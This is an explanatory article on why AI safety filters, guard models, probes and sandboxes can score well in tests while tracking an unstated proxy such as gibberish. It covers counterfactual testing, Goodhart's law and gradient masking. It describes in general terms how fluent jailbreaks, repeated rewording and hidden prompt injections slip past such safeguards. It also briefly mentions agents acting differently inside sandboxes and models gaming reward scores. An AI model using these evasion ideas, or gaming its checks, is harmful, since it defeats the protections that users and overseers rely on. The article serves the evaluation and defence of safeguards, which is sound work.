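# Safety techniques that work by accident because they track an unstated property

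## The safety techniques in question and how they are tested

Developers use safety techniques to keep language models from assisting with crimes, leaking private data or taking orders from strangers. Some of these techniques do well in tests for a reason that has little to do with danger. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) describes a filter that caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks on chatbots. The filter measured how odd and how long a text was, and these attacks ended in long strings of near-gibberish. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports an audit of the same kind of filter on 100 attacks that also sought forbidden help but were written in fluent prose. The filter flagged none of them at any of five settings.

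### Language models and the attacks on them

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from a neural network, a long chain of calculations controlled by a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody writes the rules for these probabilities by hand. Instead, training runs huge amounts of text through the network and adjusts the weights slightly when its predictions are wrong.

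After this first round, the model is good at continuing text but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous ones, so developers fine-tune it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines fine-tuning as adapting a model after its initial training by training it on additional data. This data may be sample conversations or people's ratings of the model's answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights in the same way as the first round did. The examples show which answers the developers want, but nothing in the procedure states which feature of an example makes its answer right.

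A network processes text in layers, and at each layer it produces a list of numbers for each token, called activations. Activations vary with the text, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Later layers tend to carry more abstract features than early ones. In a network that handles images, for example, early layers may pick out edges and later ones faces. Anyone with access to the network can record the activations and look for patterns that accompany a certain subject or kind of behaviour.

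A jailbreak is a prompt (the text a user submits) worded to get a model to produce output it was trained to refuse. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts jailbreaks by how much of the model the attacker can see. An attacker with access to the model's internals can run an automated search for a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to comply. An attacker who can only send prompts may wrap the request in a fictional scenario, translate it, or have another language model rewrite it. Strings found by automated search often look like gibberish, though newer methods produce readable ones. A fictional scenario looks like many other chatbot prompts.

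In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. Models now read web pages, emails and files for their users, and a stranger can hide instructions in that material to redirect the model from the user's task. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* lists prompt injection as a separate attack method, alongside others such as data poisoning, the corruption of a model's training examples. An injected instruction doesn't have to be harmful in itself. It might tell the model to forward a file, which is an ordinary request when it comes from the file's owner.

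### Five kinds of technique

Input filters examine a prompt before the model answers it. The simplest is the perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and for a text of t tokens the formula is

perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) ).

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. If the model gave every token in a text a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10; if it gave every token one in a thousand, the perplexity would be 1,000. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, justify the filter by observing that automated attacks typically produce gibberish. They set their threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter would block none of them.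 It looks for the text an attack adds to a request and leaves the request itself to the model. A more recent variant by Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, ignores isolated odd words and responds to uncertainty that keeps rising as the prompt goes on.

Perturbation defences also work on the input, but they alter it. SmoothLLM, one of six defences that Pratap and colleagues audited, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, has the model answer every copy and goes with the majority outcome. Other perturbation defences paraphrase the prompt, or delete stretches of it and check what is left. SmoothLLM relies on the assumption that a few random changes will disable a string that a computer tuned token by token, but not an honest question.

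Harmfulness classifiers try to judge content. A guard model is a separate language model that labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models, including NVIDIA's NemotronGuard and WildGuard from the research institute Ai2. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025) reproduces a typical instruction, which contains a list of unsafe categories and a conversation. The guard model must answer "safe" or "unsafe" and name any category violated. The stated target is broad. For example, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) defines a prompt as unsafe if it "requests or encourages harmful, illegal, abusive, or dangerous actions".

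A probe does a similar job from inside the model. It is a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. It adds almost no computation, because the model already computes the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic in which a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a guard model, which reads the question and answer together. Both learned from exchanges labeled by whether they contained harmful content that requires refusal. In this system, "harmful" means related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

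Defences against prompt injection are more varied. Detectors scan incoming material for injected commands. The toolkit LLM-Guard, which *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes, has trained scanners for this purpose, as well as for toxic language, confidential information and gibberish. Another approach is to fine-tune the model to ignore commands inside documents, often with special markers that separate the user's words from everything else. Both are meant to respond to an instruction from someone with no authority over the task. Other defences leave the model unchanged and restrict what the surrounding software lets it do once it has read outside material.

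Refusal tuning builds the safeguard into the model's weights. Developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or train it towards answers that people rate highly. They may also include known jailbreaks in the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this adversarial training and describes its aim as a model that refuses to cause harm "even in unfamiliar contexts". The training data usually includes harmless requests with helpful answers too, because a model that refused everything would be useless. Developers intend the tuned model to respond to the harmfulness of the request.

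A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program, or an AI agent (a model equipped with tools to act on a computer), can run without reaching the outside world. It may have no internet access, for instance, or permission to change only certain files. Unlike the other techniques, a sandbox does not sort anything into harmful and harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two reasons for using one: it limits the harm an agent can do, and it makes the agent easier to oversee. However, an isolated agent cannot do some of the jobs people want it for. The stated basis for the technique is the strength of the isolation. When testers use a sandbox to find out how an agent behaves, they also need the agent to behave similarly inside and outside it.

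### How researchers score them

The two basic measures for a technique that flags harmful items are the detection rate (often called recall), the share of harmful items it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags. The false-positive rate has to be very low because nearly all real traffic is harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The filter flags 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its alarms are false.

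To measure the false-positive rate properly, someone has to label the items, which is hardly practical for a company's live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues instead report the share of ordinary traffic that their system would refuse. This is a reasonable substitute, though it also counts justified refusals.

Most filters and classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. To compare their classifiers fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set each threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, before counting what each one missed.

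AUC (area under the curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use, so a classifier with a high AUC may still miss many attacks once its threshold is strict enough for daily use.

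The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden output or action. It suits refusal tuning and prompt-injection defences, which may not raise an alarm that testers could count. Testers can also apply it to an agent in a sandbox by counting forbidden actions. The rate depends on how success is judged. Cunningham and colleagues use language models to write a checklist for each dangerous question and to grade the answers against it. A response counts as harmful if it satisfies at least half as many points as the answer of a model without safeguards. Pratap and colleagues use a guard model, Llama Guard 3, as the judge, and had three people check a sample of its labels. Using a guard model as the judge is common but slightly awkward, because guard models are one of the families of technique under test. If the judge reacts to the wrong property, its mistakes carry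 over into the attack success rate.

A low attack success rate may also have little to do with the technique being tested. Developers tend to stack safeguards, which an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth, and the underlying model usually has its own refusal tuning. If the model would have refused every request anyway, a filter in front of it will appear to work perfectly. Pratap and colleagues therefore also ran each single-prompt attack without any defence, to see how much of the safety came from the model.

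### What a score on a fixed test set leaves open

Much of the published evidence comes from fixed collections of prompts and responses. *GLiGuard* (2026) introduces a small guard model and reports scores on five collections for prompts and four for responses, including HarmBench, BeaverTails and XSTest, which recur throughout this literature. These scores measure how often a technique's verdict agreed with the label, but not what the verdict depended on.

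If every harmful prompt in a test set ends in gibberish and every harmless prompt is clean prose, a filter that recognises harmful intent will score the same as one that reacts only to gibberish. Both will have a detection rate of 100%, a false-positive rate of zero and an AUC of 1. No statistic computed from their verdicts on that test set can distinguish them, and adding ten thousand more prompts of the same two kinds would not help. A technique can therefore succeed by accident, meaning that its good results depend on a property that its justification does not mention and that accompanies danger only under the conditions tested.

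Real test sets are messier, but the mix of items can hide the same problem. Alon and Kamfonas's test data included 23 jailbreaks written by people as well as the 359 generated by a machine. Their filter missed all 23, but its overall detection rate was still 93%. Their summary measure, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was 94.2%. If human-written jailbreaks had made up half of the attacks, the same filter would have caught only about half. Alon and Kamfonas state this limit, so only a reader who stopped at the overall score would be misled. If a paper did not break down its results by type of attack, its readers could not detect the problem.

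To tell the two imaginary filters apart, a test must include harmful requests in clean prose or harmless requests with gibberish attached. Some collections are a step in this direction. XSTest, for example, includes both safe and harmful questions to catch over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests that only resemble harmful ones.

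## What it means for a technique to work for an unstated reason

A filter that reacts only to gibberish can match one that recognises harmful intent for as long as gibberish and harmful intent turn up in the same prompts. The target property, P, is what a technique should respond to, such as harmful intent. The proxy property, Q, is what it in fact responds to, such as unusual wording. A technique is an accidental success when it does well in tests and three things are true:

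1. The technique responds to Q.
2. Q accompanies P under the test conditions but need not accompany it elsewhere.
3. The justification for the technique does not mention Q.

"Accidental" here describes the match between Q and P. The technique's designers may still have been careful, and its test results may be reproducible.

Experiments on the technique can show what it responds to, but not whether Q will keep accompanying P, which depends on what attackers and ordinary users do. The justification is the reason people give for trusting the technique, such as an argument in a paper or a claim on a product page, and anyone can check it by reading.

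### The counterfactual test

A tester can find out whether a technique responds to Q by changing Q while keeping P fixed and checking whether the verdict changes. For example, the tester might take a harmful request that ends in gibberish, delete the gibberish and run the filter again. The request is still harmful, so a filter that responds to harm should flag both versions. If it flags the original but passes the clean version, it was reacting to the gibberish. The two prompts are a matched pair, alike in everything except the property under test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls tests of this kind contrastive evaluations. These tests compare outputs within each matched set because an average over the whole test set can hide the differences between them.

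The tester should also do the reverse and change P while Q stays fixed, for instance by attaching the same gibberish to a question about baking bread. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes this version for a program that identifies birds in photographs. If the program recognises gulls by the water behind them, it will also label a warbler in front of water as a gull. The reverse test matters because a filter may be unaffected by gibberish but respond to some other proxy instead of harm, such as alarming vocabulary, and deleting the gibberish would not reveal that.

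The counterfactual test considers only a filter's verdict, which can stay the same when its score changes. In one of Vandenburgh's examples, a program computes the score x + 0.3xy, where x is 1 if the target property is present and 0 if not, and y is 1 if an irrelevant property is present and 0 if not. The program answers "present" if the score is above 0.5. When the target is present, the score is 1.3 with the irrelevant property and 1 without it. When the target is absent, the score is always 0. The irrelevant property therefore changes the score but not the answer. If the operator raised the threshold to 1.1, however, the program would miss every case in which the target was present without the irrelevant property. A filter that passes the counterfactual test at one threshold may therefore fail it at another.

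Some real systems fail such tests. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* reports that harmless reference documents pushed guard models' verdicts towards "safe" even when the query stayed the same. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines a guardrail that gives an agent predictions about the consequences of its actions. With one model, irrelevant text in place of the predictions raised the safety score by about 3.5 points, though the agent completed fewer tasks.

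### How the detection rate can collapse while the filter stays the same

Write the detection rate as Pr(flag | harmful), the probability of a flag given that the input is harmful. If the filter responds to Q alone, it treats harmful and harmless inputs with Q alike, and the detection rate is

Pr(flag | harmful) = Pr(flag | Q) × Pr(Q | harmful) + Pr(flag | not Q) × Pr(not Q | harmful).

If Q is the unstated property, Pr(flag | Q) and Pr(flag | not Q) describe the filter, while Pr(Q | harmful) and Pr(not Q | harmful) describe the attacks and are outside the control of the filter's designers. A test on a fixed collection of attacks measures only the combined result, which is the overall rate at which the filter flags harmful inputs.

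Suppose a filter flags exactly the inputs with Q, and Q occurs in 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless prompts. The filter then detects 90% of attacks. If attackers change their habits and only 10% of attacks have Q, the detection rate falls to 10%, even though the filter and its 1% false-positive rate haven't changed. The table shows the results for 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Q in 90% of attacks | Q in 10% of attacks |
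|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless prompts flagged, out of 9,900 | 99 | 99 |
| Total flags | 189 | 109 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 48% | 9% |

An operator who watched only the number of alarms would see it fall by about two-fifths and might conclude that attacks had become rarer. A filter that tracks Q less exactly has the same problem. If it flags 95% of inputs with Q and 2% of those without, its detection rate falls from about 86% to about 11%.

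### Stated proxies, weak techniques and shortcuts

Many techniques use a proxy without working by accident. Jain and colleagues, for example, name the proxy (gibberish) when they justify their perplexity filter, so readers can predict that it will miss fluent attacks. Naming the proxy doesn't make the filter stronger, but it does make the filter's good scores less likely to mislead.

A technique that works by accident can outscore one that works for its stated reason. Imagine a filter that responds to harmful intent, but unreliably, so that it catches 60% of attacks however they are worded. On the original test, the gibberish filter catches 90%. Once only 10% of attacks have Q, the gibberish filter catches 10%, while the other still catches 60%. A developer who chose between them by their original test scores would have picked the filter that does worse after the attacks change.

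The closest concept in machine learning is the shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. As an example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the objects appeared in other positions it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location rather than shape. They note that the network could not have inferred from the training pictures that shape was what mattered.

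The paper also describes a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals.

Many accidental successes are shortcuts, but not all are, and a shortcut need not be an accidental success. A shortcut is something a system learned, whereas people write the rule for a perplexity filter by hand, and a sandbox may involve no learning at all. A shortcut also remains a shortcut after its developers document it, while accidental success depends on what people believe about the technique as well as on how it works. In an anecdote that Geirhos and colleagues retell, laboratory rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, although rats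 have poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, so the researchers' explanation was wrong even though the rats could find their way through that maze.

### Underspecification

It is puzzling when a model learns a proxy even though a rule that follows P would have scored just as well. D'Amour and colleagues use underspecification to explain how this can happen. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data, which are examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training. The procedure then returns one of these predictors more or less arbitrarily.

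A simple example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the daily transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.4 with a five-day illness gives 0.2, and so does a rate of 1.2 with a one-day illness. Both fit the early weeks equally well, but at the peak, about 15% of the population would be infectious at once with the five-day illness, compared with about 1.5% with the one-day illness.

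D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic records, each using a different selection from groups of closely correlated genetic variants. The predictors performed about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied far more on other subjects. How well a predictor ranked on British subjects was almost useless for predicting how well it would rank on the others (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean an identical order).

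Underspecification is a property of a training procedure, whereas accidental success is a property of a particular technique and the reasons people give for it. An underspecified procedure may well return a predictor that follows P, but its developers could not tell this from the held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with cases in which relying on a proxy improves the test score, so training favours it, as with a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The difference matters for retraining, because a second run will probably learn a proxy that improves the score again, whereas a second run of an underspecified procedure may produce a predictor that follows something other than P, with the same score but different failures.

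### True belief held by luck

Philosophers have long debated cases in which people are right for the wrong reason. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but hardly anyone would call it knowledge.

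The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* retells a later case, by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, that is closer to the testing of a filter. Pete knows that Sure-Fire matches have always lit when struck. He strikes one and it lights. Unknown to him, this match has a defect that prevents friction from lighting it, and a freak burst of radiation set it off. Unlike Smith, Pete reasoned only from true evidence. The evidence for a safety technique may also be true, in that the attacks were harmful and the filter flagged them, even though harm had nothing to do with the flags.

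The comparison has limits. Smith and Pete are lucky once, whereas a filter that follows Q may be right thousands of times in a row. Vandenburgh adds that someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock is using a sound method, and the problem is in the surroundings. A classifier that uses the wrong feature relies on luck in the method itself.

Some attempts to repair the definition of knowledge resemble the counterfactual test. Robert Nozick proposed a condition called sensitivity, which requires that the person would not hold the belief if it were false. This is the reverse test, in which P changes and the verdict should change too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), most epistemologists now reject this condition. One reason is that it would allow a man to know that he has hands but not that no demon is deceiving him about having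 them. This objection doesn't apply to the counterfactual test, because the test is used to find out what a filter responds to, not to define knowledge.

Ernest Sosa's alternative, the safety condition, requires the belief to be true in all nearby situations in which the person holds it. For a classifier, the nearby situations are those it is reasonably likely to meet. Vandenburgh concludes that a classifier need only withstand the tricks that are likely where people use it, and that keeping attackers away from its inputs can be as good as making it robust. That is sensible advice for a hospital scanner, but a public chatbot accepts text from anyone, so even a contrived attack is a nearby situation for its filters.

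### A smoke detector, a watchdog and an unread warning

A smoke detector detects fires indirectly, by responding to particles in the air. People know this is how it works, and they know that most things that burn in a house give off smoke, so its success isn't accidental. They can also predict its errors, for example that burnt toast will set it off and that it may miss a clean-burning alcohol flame.

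Suppose a watchdog barks at people in hats, every burglar so far has worn a hat, and the owner tells the neighbours that the dog can sense bad intentions. This meets all three conditions. The dog's perfect record will last only until a burglar comes without a hat, which any burglar could easily do. If the owner notices the pattern and tells the neighbours that the dog barks at hats, the success is no longer accidental in the sense defined here, though the house is no safer than before. The condition about justification is meant to identify cases in which people draw the wrong conclusion from a good record, and the owner no longer does.

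The hardest case is a filter whose deployer never reads its published limits. Alon and Kamfonas wrote that their filter missed jailbreaks written by people. Suppose a company installs the filter and tells its customers that it "detects jailbreaks". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adopts a view from educational testing on which validity belongs to the interpretation or use of a score, not to the test that produced it. By the same reasoning, whether a success is accidental depends on the justification given for it. The filter's success is accidental under the company's justification but not under Alon and Kamfonas's, although the code is identical. Stating the limits in a paper therefore does not protect people who rely on a summary that omits them.

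### From "it responds to Q" to "its score does not support its use elsewhere"

The worry about accidental success rests on an argument that is easy to state too strongly. Set out in full, it runs:

1. In the test, the technique's verdicts depended on Q and not on P.
2. Its detection rate therefore reflects how often Q accompanied P in the test data.
3. That frequency is evidence about other conditions only if there is reason to expect Q and P to stay together there.
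4. The technique's justification gives no such reason, because it does not mention Q.
5. So the score and the justification together do not support using the technique under other conditions.

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that, in general, a score implies a conclusion only when combined with further assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence. Here the missing assumption is that Q and P will continue to occur together.

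Showing that the verdicts depended on Q requires a counterfactual test. A drop in performance on new data is not enough, since the new attacks might be in a language the filter handles badly. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation and safety, makes the same point about proxy failures in general, that a symptom alone does not identify the mechanism. Many techniques probably respond to both P and Q, in which case only part of the score is in doubt.

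A critic could also fairly reply that test sets are samples, and that statistics exists to draw conclusions from samples. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions under which a score is a good estimate of future performance: the test items played no part in building the system, they are random draws from the same population as the later inputs, and there are enough of them. If these conditions hold, the gibberish filter's 90% is a good forecast, whatever property the filter responds to. The argument therefore doesn't count against using a technique on more of the same traffic, but it still applies to attacks that people have yet to invent, because nobody can randomly sample those in advance.

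Scores can change a lot even when the change in conditions looks minor. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by imitating the original procedure. Image classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, though they kept their ranking. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave language models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised scores by about 5 percentage points on a test of social bias and about 20 on a test of sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), but made almost no difference on a test of factual recall. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so the gaps reflect the whole procedure and not a change in the models.

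A filter that tracks Q may still work well in other settings, but the original justification gives no reason to expect that. A deployer can supply the missing reason by explaining why Q will continue to accompany P in those settings.

### Don't all measurements use proxies?

One objection is that every instrument would fail this standard. Nobody observes temperature directly, for example. *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, describes how Galileo measured it in 1592 by the contraction of air, which drew water up a tube, long before anyone had a theory of heat as molecular motion. If he didn't need a theory, the objection goes, the designer of a filter shouldn't need one either.

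The designer does not need a deep theory, but does need some account of why P and Q go together. For Galileo's instrument, the account was that air expands regularly when heated, which anyone could check by warming the tube. This left out air pressure, which also changed the water level, even at a constant temperature, because the tube was open to the atmosphere. Later makers knew what the level depended on, so they were able to fix this by sealing the tube.

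The same question has a fairly good answer for a perplexity filter. The early automated attacks chose each token for its effect on the model, without regard to readability, so they came out as gibberish. Gibberish is therefore a real sign of an attack, but only of one produced this way, because a request for dangerous help doesn't have to be worded strangely. The watchdog's owner has no answer, because burglars don't need to wear hats.

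Safety benchmarks also often don't explain why they should measure safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews about 210 benchmarks and finds that only 38% explicitly ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. It describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which a set of prompts stands in for safety and a numerical score stands in for the model's behaviour on those prompts.

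Some of the people that safety techniques measure want the measurement to be wrong, which was not a problem for Galileo. A child who hopes to stay home from school can hold the thermometer against a lamp to fake a fever, and attackers have stronger motives than the child. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, covers such cases.

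## How the link breaks: changed conditions and deliberate attack

A proxy Q can stop tracking its target P because of distribution shift or an adaptive attack. Distribution shift is unintentional. The users, languages or topics change, or the developer replaces the model, and Q accompanies P less often than before. In an adaptive attack, someone looks for inputs that have P without Q. Both reduce the detection rate by lowering Pr(Q | harmful), but an attacker can choose the value of that probability, so inputs with P but not Q may become the usual case even if they were rare in ordinary traffic.

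### Changed conditions

Any technique tuned on past data depends on future inputs resembling that data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) calls this a stationarity assumption and lists gradual changes in language use and switching between languages among the things that violate it.

Some changes leave the link intact. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic comments, distinguishes several kinds of change. In label shift, the share of harmful inputs changes, but harmful and harmless inputs each look the same as before. Q therefore accompanies P as often as before and the detection rate holds, though the share of alarms that are correct will change. The link can weaken under covariate shift, where the inputs themselves change, and under concept drift, where the right label for an input changes, for instance when a harmless word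 becomes a slur.

The link often breaks when people use a system in a new language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises a guard model's "unsafe" score. A guard model could learn this if most of the Arabic or Hindi in its training data came from translated attacks. It would do well on a test set with the same mix, but would flag recipes and homework questions once people started writing to it in those languages.

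It is hard to predict whether a new language will make a safeguard weaker or stronger. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) examines how 61 model configurations responded to harmful prompts in 10 languages. It found that 22 of them were more vulnerable in English, although researchers usually expect safeguards to be weakest in languages with little training data.

The inputs can also stay the same while the model changes. A probe reads activations, and a new version of a model produces different activations for the same prompt. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze them, and ran the same prompts through updated versions of the models. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. In the worst case it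 rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never moved by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only the AUC would have missed these changes. The AUC can stay this stable when an update shifts the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reported a far worse collapse in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. The AUC of their toxicity classifier fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, no better than guessing, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. But they simulated the updates by disturbing the vector of numbers that the classifier reads, and they caution that real updates may behave differently. The disturbances were also large. By the formula for the random-noise version, noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions adds up to about 60% of the vector's length. Shire and Kim used real updates, so their results are probably a better guide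 to what developers should expect.

### A 1% gap in each setting

Suppose a filter flags every prompt with property Q, and 99% of naturally worded harmful requests have Q. A service receives 1,000 harmful requests a month from people who have never heard of the filter and who give up if it stops them. About 10 requests get through. If a change in the user base doubled the share of harmful requests without Q to 2%, about 20 would get through. This is a good filter unless a single answer could do great damage.

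Suppose one person wants one forbidden answer and can keep rewording the request. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of lacking Q, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. A person might give up before then, but a program will keep trying, and an attacker who learns something from each refusal will need fewer attempts. The attacker can then reuse the wording that worked and share it with others, and if all of next month's 1,000 requests use it, the filter will detect none of them.

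Under deliberate attack, the size of the gap between Q and harmfulness matters less than whether the gap exists and how long it takes to find. Rewording would be useless if nobody could express a harmful request without Q, but few proxies are tied that closely to what they track.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law covers failures with different causes, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate into four variants in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, so it keeps whatever scores above a threshold on M.

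Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. If M = G + noise, the items with the highest M tend to have positive noise as well as a high G. When G and the noise are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, an item that scores 4 has an expected G of only 2. A developer who tries 50 filters on a small set of attacks and keeps the best one should therefore expect it to do somewhat worse on the next set, even if the new attacks come from the same source. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because someone who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them.

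In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes M outside the range in which anyone has observed its relation to G. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Similarly, a developer might train a model to lower the harm score that a guard model gives its answers. A lower score means less harm among ordinary answers, but enough training could produce answers unlike any the guard model learned from, and a low score on those may not indicate low harm.

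In causal Goodhart, M and G are correlated, but the reason for the correlation no longer applies when someone changes M directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from reward models, which score answers during fine-tuning. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting answers for a high score then makes them longer but no better. Similarly, careful answers about medicines often contain a warning, so a model trained to add warnings might score as safer while its advice stayed the same.

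In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals breaks the relation. For example, a user might reword a forbidden request until a filter passes it. An adversary may exploit any of the other three mechanisms, so the category describes who causes the failure more than how it happens.

None of Manheim and Garrabrant's four Goodhart effects defines accidental success, which can exist before any optimisation, but some of them describe how it ends. Adversarial Goodhart fits the adaptive attack, and causal Goodhart applies when developers train a model against the proxy. Extremal Goodhart is the closest match for distribution shift, because in both cases a relation holds in one region and fails in another. The match is loose because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one caused by optimisation, and a service can gain users in Delhi without any optimisation. Regressional Goodhart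 affects every imperfect measure, including those that everyone knows rely on a proxy, so it does not distinguish accidental success from other cases.

### Gradient masking in image recognition

Image recognition had a similar problem years before chatbots did. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find one by using the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. They change the image slightly in that direction, recalculate the gradient and repeat. Researchers proposed many defences and reported that this search failed against them.

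Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven of them disabled the search for errors without removing the errors, which is called gradient masking. Some inserted a step that had no usable gradient. Others added randomness, so that the gradient pointed in a different direction each time it was calculated, or passed the image through so many repeated calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large. Once Athalye and colleagues had restored a usable gradient, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other one partially. The table gives three examples.

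| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as its designers reported | Accuracy under the later attack |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| "Purifying" the image with a generative model (PixelDefend) | 46% | 9% |
| Recoding pixel values (thermometer encoding), plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Thermometer encoding comes closest to accidental success. It replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Its designers meant it to stop the network from behaving too linearly, which they saw as the source of its weakness, but it mostly worked by breaking the gradient. Adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy, so adding the encoding had made the network weaker. Random resizing, by contrast, was meant to obstruct attackers through randomness. Its designers dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". They were roughly right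 about how the defence worked but wrong about what attackers could do.

In the published results for thermometer encoding, adversarial images made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger attack, with full access to the defended network, left it at 80%. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so the stronger attack had to be faulty. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a faulty attack: one large step works better than many small ones, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based search misses, or the attack sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit.

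Evaluators learned that an attack may fail because of its own flaws rather than because the defence works. Athalye and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the attacker may know and do, and then designing an attack with full knowledge of the finished defence. They also recommend counting an attack on an image as successful if any of several methods works on it. If two methods each succeed on a different half of the images, their average success rate is 50%, but an attacker who tries both will succeed every time. Even a careful evaluation cannot prove that a defence works, because a new attack could still break it. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and their results held up. They had claimed much less, with accuracies under attack of about 47% and 15%.

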